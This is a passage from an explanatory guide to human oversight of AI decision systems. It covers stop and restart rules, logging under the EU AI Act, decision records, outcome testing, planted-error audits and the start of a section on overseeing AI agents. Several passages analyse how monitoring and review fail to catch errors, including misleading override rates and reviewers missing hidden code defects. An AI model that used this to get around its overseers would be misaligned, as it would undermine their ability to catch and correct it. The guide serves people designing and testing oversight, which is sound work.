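One possible rule is that any authorised overseer may stop the system, but two must agree to restart it. The case for easy stopping depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one more day with a faulty system does ten times as much harm as one unnecessary day without it. If *p* is the probability of a fault, stopping is better when 10*p* is larger than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9%. A technician who stops the system whenever she sees a 20% chance of a fault will be wrong four times out of five, but on average stopping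 will still do less harm than leaving the system running.

When a system is easy to stop, people will sometimes stop it needlessly, which disrupts work. If three people can each stop the system, and each does so needlessly in 5% of weeks, there will be a needless stop in about 14% of weeks, or roughly seven a year. If each lasts two days, caseworkers will do about 112 hours of extra work a year. The city can probably manage that, but a hospital that had to postpone treatment each time might not. Frequent false alarms can also lead an organisation to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed its cars' emergency braking by one second.

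The office should make stops less disruptive before it makes them harder to order. The technician could stop the recommended refusals for only the group of families where the errors occurred. The office can keep a list of caseworkers who are ready to take over, and practise the handover twice a year. It should also avoid punishing a technician for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, since she might then wait too long the next time.

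Restarting a system calls for more caution than stopping it because a mistaken restart is harder to notice. Caseworkers feel the effects of an unnecessary stop the same day and will complain about it. If someone restarts a faulty system, wrong refusals may go out for weeks before anybody sees the pattern.

Requiring two people to agree means that either can block the restart. If each would wrongly approve the restart of a faulty system 20% of the time, and they judge independently, both would do so only 4% of the time. But if each would wrongly block a safe restart 5% of the time, at least one would delay the restart in 9.75% of cases. The protection against wrongful approval largely disappears if the second person works for the first, so the compliance officer is a better partner for the technician than the manager's deputy.

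The two people also need evidence that the fault is gone. In air traffic control, system changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. The aid office could run the repaired system in the background while caseworkers decide by hand. Five days would give it only about 60 recommended refusals, too few to detect a moderate rise in errors, so it should also test the system on several hundred old files that experts have already checked, including files of the kind that caused the stop. If the results are good for most families but unclear for the self-employed, the office can restart the system for everyone else.

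This rule suits systems that people can do without for a while. If switching a system off would be dangerous, the organisation should make it harder to do. Gaube and colleagues describe a division of authority in which air traffic controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors, while supervisors decide whether to switch a system on or off. A controller can then reject one bad suggestion without switching off the software for colleagues who are relying on it.

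The arguments for these rules rest on reasoning about downsides rather than on experiments with AI overseers, so an organisation should adjust the rules based on its own experience. If the technician has stopped the system six times in a year and never found a fault, the threshold may be too low. If one of the six stops revealed a serious fault, the other five may have been worthwhile. She and the manager should agree on any change while the system is running normally, before another dispute arises.

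## Recording decisions and documenting the design

The technician and her manager can judge whether six stops in a year were worthwhile only if somebody recorded why she ordered each one and what the office found afterwards. An organisation needs three kinds of record for this, because people write them at different times and use them for different purposes.

| Record | What it contains | Who writes it | Who uses it, and for what |
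|---|---|---|---|
| Design document | Who oversees what, how and why | The planners, before the system starts and after every change | Managers, new staff and auditors, to see what should happen |
| System log | Inputs, outputs, versions, errors and times | The software, automatically | Technicians and the provider, to trace faults, and regulators, to check that the system ran as approved |
| Decision record | What a reviewer saw, thought and decided in one case | The reviewer, with software filling in most fields | Analysts, to find patterns, and appeals staff, to examine a single case |

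Suppose an appeal reveals that the city's aid office refused a family whose breadwinner had just lost his job. The log shows that the system used an income figure from before the job ended. The decision record shows that the caseworker never saw the employment contract, which should have been on her screen according to the design document. Comparing all three, the office finds that last month's software update removed it. The office would probably have blamed the data if it had only the log, or the caseworker if it had only the decision record.

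### The design document

The template from Gaube and colleagues is a good starting point for the design document. It has one part for the job the AI system does and two for oversight. An organisation fills in the oversight parts once each for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, so a complete version has 28 entries. The last column shows what the aid office might write, using its real-time oversight as the example.

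| Part | Field | What to describe | Aid office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | Goals, risks and measurable outcomes | Decide on emergency aid quickly, with no more than 60 wrongful refusals a year |
| Task | AI system | Components, functions, inputs, outputs, autonomy and known weaknesses | Recommends aid or refusal from register data, and is weak on seasonal income |
| Task | People | Skills, discretion, responsibilities and intentions | Caseworkers make every final decision and want to clear their queue |
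| Task | Organisation | Hierarchy, rules and procedures | Caseworkers report to the office manager |
| Oversight | Oversight task | Purpose, goals, outcomes and the risks of overseeing | Catch at least 75% of wrong refusals, without making families wait too long |
| Oversight | Technology (optional) | Properties, functions, failure modes, interfaces and signals | The screen shows the date of the income data, unless the register is offline |
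| Oversight | Personnel | Skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions | Caseworkers can override a refusal but can't stop the system |
| Oversight | Organisation | Team, rules, committees, reporting, coordination and constraints | They report errors to the analyst and have 20 minutes per file |
| Process | Monitor | Signals, how to interpret them and how often to check | Read the contract and payslips for every recommended refusal |
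| Process | Assess risk | How overseers judge a risk | Ask whether a refusal would leave the family without money this month |
| Process | Decide | Decision rules and how to document reasons | Approve alone, but get a colleague's agreement to refuse aid the system recommended |
| Process | Intervene | Types of intervention and their timing | Override before the letter goes out |

The field for intentions is easy to skip, but it can reveal conflicting goals early. An office that writes "clear the queue" beside "catch 75% of wrong refusals" should at least ask whether 20 minutes is enough for both. The field for the risks of oversight is also useful, since few planners would otherwise list the harm their own reviews could do.

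Gaube and colleagues suggest that users choose the layers relevant to their role, concentrate on those they are responsible for, and change or omit prompts that don't fit. This keeps the work manageable, but a city could document only real-time oversight because it assumes the provider handles systemic oversight, while the provider assumes the city does. The city should therefore write down which person or company is responsible for each layer it leaves empty, and ask them to confirm it.

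Teams of co-authors tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring example, it exposed the risk that each overseer would leave a problem to the others. Gaube and colleagues report that in all four cases it clarified responsibilities and the support that overseers need. Good entries required both people who know the job and specialists in technology and AI governance.

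The four versions differ a lot because the researchers chose not to make them consistent. The insulin version has no compliance layer, even though it describes the devices as heavily regulated. The air traffic team added a part that isn't in the template, on how information moves between layers and how to evaluate the result. Most organisations would probably want such a part.

This exercise tested whether the template is usable, as judged by people who had helped write the paper. It didn't compare the template with a simpler checklist or measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. A completed template is therefore no evidence that oversight works. For example, the Polish job centres could truthfully have written "advisers may change the profile" under the "authority" heading.

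An office can make the document more informative by adding to each entry the date of the last check, the person responsible for it and the evidence behind it. An entry such as "Catch at least 75% of wrong refusals" is only an aim until somebody adds the result of a trial. The first version takes about 40 hours of work if five people spend two half-days on it. The document will go out of date unless someone revises it whenever the system or the staffing changes.

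### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has detailed rules for providers' documentation and for logs, but it covers individual human decisions in much less detail. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

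The article does not specify which events to log, except for remote biometric identification systems. Those systems' logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not require the logs to include anything about the reviewer.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together closely. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes from one party to another, where people checked the system and who was responsible for the final decision. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, but it is sensible design advice, especially the proposal to record the system's declared role beside its observed one. The office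 should want to know if the design document calls the aid system advisory but caseworkers accept its advice within seconds.

Providers (*Article 19*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) and deployers (*Article 26*, European Commission) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short. If a family has three months to appeal and the appeals office takes another five to rule, a city that deletes its logs after six months will lose the evidence before the ruling. If the system runs on the provider's computers, the city may not control any logs, so its contract should guarantee access to them.

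Two further duties concern documents that the provider writes:

- The **technical documentation** must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and a description of changes over the system's life. The full list is in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The provider has to keep this documentation for ten years, under the rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.
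- The **instructions for use** must give the deployer the system's accuracy, known limitations and oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*.

A provider can't know who in the city's office will watch the dashboard or cover for a sick caseworker, so the city still needs its own design document. The city can start with the provider's instructions when writing the document.

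According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logging duty starts on the same dates as the human oversight duties, the first of which is in December 2027.

### The draft standard on logging

A European standard is meant to turn Article 12 into technical requirements. The draft, prEN 18229-1, opened for comments on 28 May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. If the schedule holds, providers of the first group of systems would have about six months to apply it. Under the standards bodies' exceptional measures, a draft that gets a positive response can skip the formal vote, and CEN-CENELEC would then address comments only in the next version. If that happens with the logging standard, the first edition could contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

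The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as supplying the technical foundation and the European one as connecting it to the Act. Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June.

Parts of the draft are already useful. It defines an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a log could record that nobody opened a case before its deadline. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft would also require the provider to arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the aid office, that suggests keeping logs for well over six months.

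Its definition of traceability may be too narrow for an overseer. The logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system could meet this definition even if caseworkers approved every output without reading it.

### A specimen decision record

The aid office has to create the record of human judgement itself. This is what one might look like for a caseworker who overrides a recommended refusal:

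| Field | Entry | Could the office reconstruct it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 3117, recommended refusal | Yes, from the file |
| System version | 4.2, installed on 1 March 2028 | Yes, if the provider keeps a release history |
| What the caseworker saw | Monthly income of €2,450, dated 20 January; employment contract; no payslip for February | No, because the register and the file may have changed |
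| Her own view, locked at 10:15 | Approve, because the job has ended | No |
| The system's output, shown at 10:15 | Refuse, 86% certain, income above the limit | Only from a log, or by running the same version on the same data |
| Decision | Approve, 14 March 2028, 10:21 | Yes, from the letter to the family |
| Reason | The seasonal contract ended on 31 January (contract, page 2) | Not reliably |
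| Whether she could still intervene | Yes, the office had not sent a letter | Only if the software recorded when letters went out |
| Time taken | 17 minutes | Only if the software recorded the start and end |
| Escalation | Sent to the analyst as a possible error with seasonal work | Yes, if the analyst kept the message |

The field for the caseworker's own view will be empty in most cases, because the office asks for a first judgement in only a random tenth of them. The software can fill in nearly everything else. If the caseworker needs 90 seconds to type her reason and any escalation, recording 3,000 recommended refusals a year takes 75 hours.

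Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw and whether intervention was possible at that moment. Royce Priem replies that these facts exist only at the time of the decision and that later paperwork cannot recover them. Both are giving opinions in an online forum, and Phiri promotes a framework for such records, but the point is easy to confirm with the specimen. If the office opens the file in September, it will find the February payslip that arrived in April and may conclude that the caseworker had better evidence than she did.

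The office can prevent this by recording which values and document versions were on the screen. This record takes less space than a screenshot of every file and copies less of the family's private information, but it works only as long as the office keeps the documents themselves. In air traffic control, where a few seconds can matter, Gaube and colleagues describe systems that log every action by a controller and the conversations with pilots and supervisors. An aid office would learn little more from that much detail.

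### How records fail

A caseworker who writes her reason after the decision may describe the argument that sounds best instead of the one that persuaded her. She will be more tempted to do this if a complaint has already arrived. The software can reduce the problem by locking her reason when she decides, dating any later addition, and asking for a fact that someone else can check, such as "contract, page 2". This takes her a little more time on every file and makes honest corrections clumsier. The record also can't show whether the contract changed her mind.

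Drop-down lists save time but tend to produce entries like "professional judgement", from which an analyst can learn nothing. The office could ask for one written sentence for each override and for a random tenth of accepted recommendations. Including accepted cases would avoid repeating the Polish design, in which advisers had to give reasons only when they disagreed with the software. With 250 recommended refusals and 60 overrides a month, the analyst would read 79 sentences, which would take about four hours at three minutes each.

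Other records are good, but nobody reads them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that someone knows how to retrieve the relevant logs. A simple test is to pick three old cases every quarter and have a colleague who wasn't involved rebuild each decision from the records. At two hours per case, this takes 24 hours a year, and it will also reveal gaps in the logs that a dashboard doesn't show.

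Records can make it easier to blame a caseworker for failures outside her control, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. A record that shows a caseworker's name and a review time of 40 seconds looks damning if it leaves out the 90 files in her queue that day. The software should add the length of the queue and the staff on duty to each record. The office should also agree in writing to use decision records to find errors, and to use them for discipline only in defined cases such as deliberate falsification. The manager will then need other evidence, and probably more time, to deal with a caseworker who is careless.

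Even with that promise, a detailed record of someone's working day is surveillance. The office can limit the surveillance by recording when a caseworker opens and closes a file but not her keystrokes, and by replacing names with codes. A supervisor can still spot an unusual pattern in the override rates for each code, and someone outside the caseworker's line of management can hold the key to the names. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* likewise recommends defining who can access logs and under what conditions. In a team of ten, though, colleagues will guess whom some of the codes stand for, and with less data the analyst can't tell whether a caseworker read the contract or only opened it.

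Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers in the EU must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that national laws and collective agreements may protect workers further. An office would do well to discuss the decision record at the same time, because caseworkers who distrust the record will write as little as possible.

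### From records to changes

Records improve a system only if someone is required to act on the patterns in them. In the head-scan example, senior radiologists and safety staff look for near misses, rising numbers of IT support requests, unusual processing times and clusters of overrides. Compliance officers look for signals such as patients' negligence claims. The example sets no numerical thresholds, so a department that adopted it would have to decide how many overrides count as a cluster.

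The aid office might begin with these triggers:

| Pattern | Who must answer | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten overrides in a month for the same reason | The provider | Test the system on cases of that kind |
| Overrides fall by half after an update | The technician | Check whether the system improved or the screen changed |
| More than a tenth of reviews take under three minutes | The office manager | Check the workload before speaking to any caseworker |
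| More than 1% of decisions have no record | The technician | Repair the software and have a caseworker review those files again |
| Two successful appeals over an error no caseworker reported | The analyst | Search accepted recommendations for the same error |

Some of these triggers will be false alarms. If the office watches 12 patterns and each crosses its threshold by chance in 2% of months, there will be at least one false alarm in about one month in five. That is tolerable because the first step is to look at cases, which takes hours, rather than to stop the system.

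Whoever must answer should reply in writing within, say, two weeks. The reply can be a change, a refusal with reasons, or a request for specific further evidence by a fixed date. If no reply comes, the question goes to the director. The city should put the provider's deadline in the purchase contract, because otherwise the provider has no obligation to answer a caseworker's report.

Some evidence requires action sooner than a two-week deadline allows. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The design document should name the person who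 decides when to suspend use and report, and a deputy.

When the office changes a rule, it should date the new version of the design document and keep the old one. Otherwise an appeals officer may judge a decision from March by rules that caseworkers first saw in June.

Somebody also has to check whether the change worked. Suppose caseworkers cite seasonal work in 25 overrides a month, and after the provider's repair the number drops to three. The repair may have succeeded, or caseworkers may have stopped reporting the error because they expect nobody to fix it. The analyst can find out by having a second caseworker review a random sample of seasonal workers' files, including those where the first caseworker accepted the recommendation.

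## Testing whether the process beats a single checkpoint

A second reading of seasonal workers' files can show whether one repair worked. But to find out whether the analyst, alerts, second reviewers and records together do more for families than one caseworker would alone, the office has to compare the two arrangements. An ordinary compliance audit doesn't make that comparison.

### Checklists and outcome tests

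*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check oversight under the AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that overseers know about automation bias and have adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. In an outcome test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice wrong outputs, override them correctly and step in when necessary.

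A checklist shows what the organisation has put in place, and an outcome test shows what people do with it. A checklist can prove that a process is inadequate, for example by showing that there is no stop button. But a button on the screen doesn't prove that the technician would press it in time, or that the system would then stop. Much the same is true of the checks in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which include whether an organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and whether the system records its actions.

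Checklists take little effort, but it is hard to know when one is complete. An auditor could keep adding items, such as overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can afterwards justify whatever it did as the best possible option. An organisation can guard against this by writing down, before the test begins, the result it needs, as the city did with its limit of 60 wrongful refusals.

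Outcome tests need people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. The tests also need a right answer to compare with. Anyone can check a transcript against a recording, but people may disagree about whether a hiring score was fair. An update to the system or a change of staff could invalidate an old result, but it is unclear how often to repeat a test, a problem that the later version of the paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, also raises.

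Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for example by running an outcome test if the checklist gives no clear result. Running the test only then saves money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. For the harms that matter most, an organisation should run an outcome test even if it has met every item on the checklist.

### Four arrangements to compare

A company that wants to know what its oversight achieves should compare four arrangements:

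| Arrangement | What the company learns by including it |
|---|---|
| AI alone | Whether a reviewer corrects more errors than she adds |
| Person alone | Whether the company should use the AI system at all |
| AI with one reviewer | What a single checkpoint achieves |
| AI with the full process | What the extra roles add, and what they cost |

The arrangements should handle the same cases, or cases that the company assigns at random. The experts who judge the results shouldn't know which arrangement produced them.

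For each arrangement, the company should measure the harm left after oversight, the number of correct outputs that people wrongly changed, the delay, and the staff hours. Without all four measures, it could easily pick the wrong arrangement. A process that holds every job application for a month may leave very few errors, but the best applicants will have taken other jobs by then. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar proposals from a seminar of oversight researchers, including measuring the AI system's performance with and without oversight, the cost, and the time people take to resolve a problem.

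Experts should check a random sample of outcomes to measure the harm that remains despite oversight. Complaints alone would understate it, because people may not know the complaint procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out.

Testing an AI system alone is a poor way to predict how it will perform with a reviewer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence, and a rule sent the less confident answers to a clinician. By itself, GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5 (72.8% against 72.5%). But to reach a target of 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

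The reason is that the rule works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If *c* is the share of cases that the system handles alone, *a* its accuracy on those and *h* the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, the overall accuracy is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Suppose a system handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right. To reach an overall accuracy of 83%, reviewers must get 90% of the remaining cases right, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. The system was least confident about these remaining cases, so they may be hard for people too.

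Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation either measure *h* or assume it. Their case study assumes it, so the study compares AI systems under a given standard of review without testing the reviewers. But their method also calculates the lowest *h* that would still meet the target, and an organisation can then test whether its own reviewers are that good.

They also choose the rule on one set of cases and test it on another. This matters for any oversight process, because a threshold tuned to last year's errors will look better on those errors than on new ones. If the team changes the threshold after seeing the test results, it needs fresh cases for the next test.

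### Why override rates and review times mislead

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the system and how long they take. It is tempting to use these figures as a measure of oversight because they cost nothing extra. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 scores:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores from the system | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong scores that the reviewer overrides | 18 | 15 |
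| Correct scores that the reviewer overrides | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong scores left | 2 | 85 |

Override rates alone don't show whether a reviewer is catching a system's errors. Two offices can have the same low rate, one because an attentive reviewer finds few errors in a good system, and the other because the reviewer misses most of a poor system's errors. A high rate is no better as evidence, since the reviewer may be overriding many correct outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

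Average review time can hide how unevenly a reviewer divides that time. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a recruiting manager who reads the applications that a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. It counts those rejections as solely automated decisions. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green applicants and 15 seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is 2.2 minutes. That might look acceptable on a dashboard, even though 80 people got almost no review.

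An experiment with programmers shows that visible activity can reveal little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code.

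Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases. For example, one program ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants had revealing evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

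Participants' confidence didn't help identify missed defects either, since they rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent repairing the code. Requiring ten minutes per task might lengthen reviews without improving them.

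These figures can still prompt an investigation. If a reviewer who normally takes six minutes suddenly takes one, somebody should find out why. Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar with self-ratings, which were better at showing how a person's checking changed from task to task than at showing who checked most thoroughly. To measure the catch rate, though, the organisation has to know which outputs were wrong.

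### What airports learn from planted errors

One way to test whether a process catches errors is to plant some. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds the image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the software immediately displays whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the X-ray again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

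Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport aimed to add a plant to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many plants it takes to distinguish good screeners from weaker ones, and whether the results predict how well screeners find real objects.

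They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. A value of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

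*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 plants per screener, 0.8 required 159, and 0.9 required 357. Later, screeners caught more than 90% of the plants, which left little room for differences between screeners. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 plants per screener, and 82% of them hadn't seen that many.

To test whether the scores predicted how well screeners catch real prohibited items, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle such items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's catch rate on plants went with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, than of the plants. A screener who finds 90% of plants will therefore probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

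This is good evidence that planted errors can identify weaker reviewers and track changes over time, although it comes from one airport. It also shows why an organisation shouldn't assume that the catch rate on planted errors matches the catch rate on real ones. The airport data don't include false alarms, so they can't show whether some screeners scored well just by pressing the button more often.

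### Planting errors in other work

Suppose an office plants 50 wrong outputs among its reviewers' normal work and the reviewers catch 40. The measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. If the office needs 75%, as the city's aid office does, it can't yet be confident that its reviewers meet that standard. Even if they caught 160 of 200, the interval would still include rates below 75%, running from about 74% to 85%.

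An office can combine its reviewers' results, but it will struggle to judge each person separately. If ten reviewers get five plants each and one catches four, her true catch rate could be between about 38% and 96%. A hiring manager who watches 20 videos a week would see about 30 plants a year at the airport's rate, and would need more than five years to see 159. Organisations with few cases should therefore use plants to test the process rather than to rank staff.

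The office should also mix in some outputs that experts have confirmed as correct, so that it can measure the false-alarm rate as well.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) describes images in which a weapon seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lies at a 45-degree angle in an otherwise neatly packed bag. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. An aid office could avoid such giveaways by reusing real errors from old files. But it can only reuse errors that someone found, and those were probably easier to spot than the ones everyone missed.

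Planted errors also change the work they are used to measure. If 10,000 outputs contain 20 real errors and the office adds 300 planted ones, about 94% of the wrong outputs are planted. Reviewers then see an error about every 32 outputs instead of every 500, which may keep them more alert. Airports want this effect, and it is a good reason to plant errors year-round. An office that plants errors for only one month a year may measure a catch rate that its reviewers don't achieve in the other 11.

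Feedback can have a similar effect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in their first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the next three. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. The extra care may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

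**Staff trust** is easy to lose. Reviewers who discover secret tests may feel that management is trying to catch them out, and some may spend their time looking for planted errors instead of real ones. The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, roughly how many, and how it uses the results, but not which cases contain them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on such tests. An office that plants 50 errors a year has far too little data for that, and would do better to use each miss to explain what the reviewer could have noticed.

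**Planted cases must never affect real outcomes.** At the airport, the false image disappears before anyone decides what to do with the bag. A hiring company could add invented applicants with wrong scores. Once the manager has recorded a decision, the software would reveal that the applicant was invented and remove it from the shortlist and all statistics. A separate program should check outgoing letters against the list of invented applicants, and the number removed each day should match the number added.

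If one planted case in 1,000 still slipped through, a company that used 300 a year would have such an accident about every three years. That would be embarrassing if the case were an invented job applicant but could be fatal if it were an insulin dose, which is why AESIA restricts the exercise to test environments. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a related exercise for other organisations, "mystery shopping", in which they deliberately supply misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

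### A worked comparison

Planted errors in single outputs test a reviewer, but they don't show what the other roles add. In an invented example, a company's tool transcribes video interviews and scores 10,000 applications, and 500 of the scores are wrong. One transcription fault causes 200 of these errors, spread evenly across the applications. The other 300 have no common cause.

One reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong scores corrects 200 and leaves 300.

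Suppose a technician with systemic oversight finds the fault after 2,000 applications, when it has caused 40 errors. From then on, the company correctly assesses the affected applicants by hand, which prevents the other 160 errors. The reviewer receives 340 wrong scores instead of 500. She catches 136 and misses 204, so the process leaves 96 fewer errors than the single checkpoint.

The gain is less than 160 because the reviewer would have caught 64 of those errors anyway. In general, systemic oversight prevents

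*s*(1 − *t*)(1 − *r*)

errors, where *s* is the number that share a cause, *t* the share of applications already processed when somebody finds it, and *r* the reviewer's catch rate. Here that is 200 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 96. If the reviewer caught 90% of errors, the same discovery would prevent only 16.

The extra role also takes time, so a fair test should compare it with other ways the company could use that time. Suppose the reviewer spends three minutes on each application and wrongly changes 1% of correct scores. The technician's monitoring takes 60 hours, and assessing 160 applicants by hand at 20 minutes each takes another 53. In those 113 hours, a second reviewer as good as the first could instead independently read about 2,270 randomly chosen applications.

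| Arrangement | Wrong scores left | Correct scores wrongly changed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 300 | 95 | 500 |
| One reviewer and some second readings | 273 | 116 | 613 |
| One reviewer and systemic oversight | 204 | 95 | 613 |

Systemic oversight is the best use of the extra hours in this case, although the applicants assessed by hand may wait a few days longer. Even if 5% of the hand assessments were wrong, the total would rise only from 204 to 212.

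If the 500 errors have no shared cause, however, the technician finds nothing to fix, 300 errors remain as before, and the company has spent 60 hours for no gain. Second readings in those 60 hours would have found about 14 more errors. A company can't know in advance which situation it is in, so it spends the hours partly as a precaution in case the errors do share a cause.

Much also depends on when the technician finds the fault. If she finds it only after 9,000 applications, she prevents 12 errors, fewer than the 16 that second readings would have found in the same time. Finding it early is hard because in a random sample of 100 from the first 2,000 applications, about two would be affected by the fault and three would be wrong for other reasons, which wouldn't look like a pattern. If the fault affected only people who used a certain browser, comparing browsers would reveal it much sooner.

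The company could also test this by introducing a known transcription fault into copies of old applications, feeding them to a copy of the technician's dashboard and measuring how long she takes to find it. The ICO expects employers to review automated hiring tools for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026). At 1,000 applications a month, a technician who found the fault at the second monthly review would match the example.

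### How few studies test a whole process

No published trial seems to compare a full process, with real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, against a single checkpoint and measure the harm that remains under each. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the wider field as split between largely conceptual work and controlled studies, which mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success.

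The closest studies each cover only part of the question. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, but not teams with separate oversight roles. MASAI randomly assigned women to two ways of organising mammogram reading, but it tested a single stage of review. Chatrath and colleagues measure accuracy and the amount of human review across a whole workflow, but they use assumed reviewers rather than real ones. Participants in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' seminar proposed ways to evaluate oversight but reported no results from using them.

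One reason for the gap is probably the expert time a trial would take. Suppose the hiring company wanted to confirm that its process leaves 2.04% of scores wrong instead of 3%. It would need about 4,200 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If experts took 20 minutes to check each application, the trial would require 2,800 hours, more than five times as long as the reviewer's own work.

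Random assignment is also harder for a process than for a reviewer. When the technician repairs the tool, applicants in both groups benefit, so the difference between the groups disappears when the process succeeds. The company could run two separate copies of the tool, or introduce the process in some offices several months before others. With only a few offices, however, the result might depend on which ones happened to have a serious fault that year. Several companies that use similar tools could pool their results if they agreed beforehand on what counts as an error.

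## Overseeing AI agents

A hiring tool gives each applicant one score, which an expert can later check, but an AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as running code or sending messages. If an agent takes 500 actions in a day and a developer spends 20 seconds approving each one, she will spend about two hours and 47 minutes on approvals and still not know whether the finished work is good.

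### What changes when a system acts

Most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines almost a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. Developers can run code to see whether it works, so they can check an agent's work more easily than a lawyer or a doctor could.

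The user of an agent is usually also its overseer. A developer who asks an agent to repair a website also has to judge whether each step is safe, keep track of the plan and foresee what a command might damage. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe this double role in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to check the agent's work but give them hardly any way to do it.

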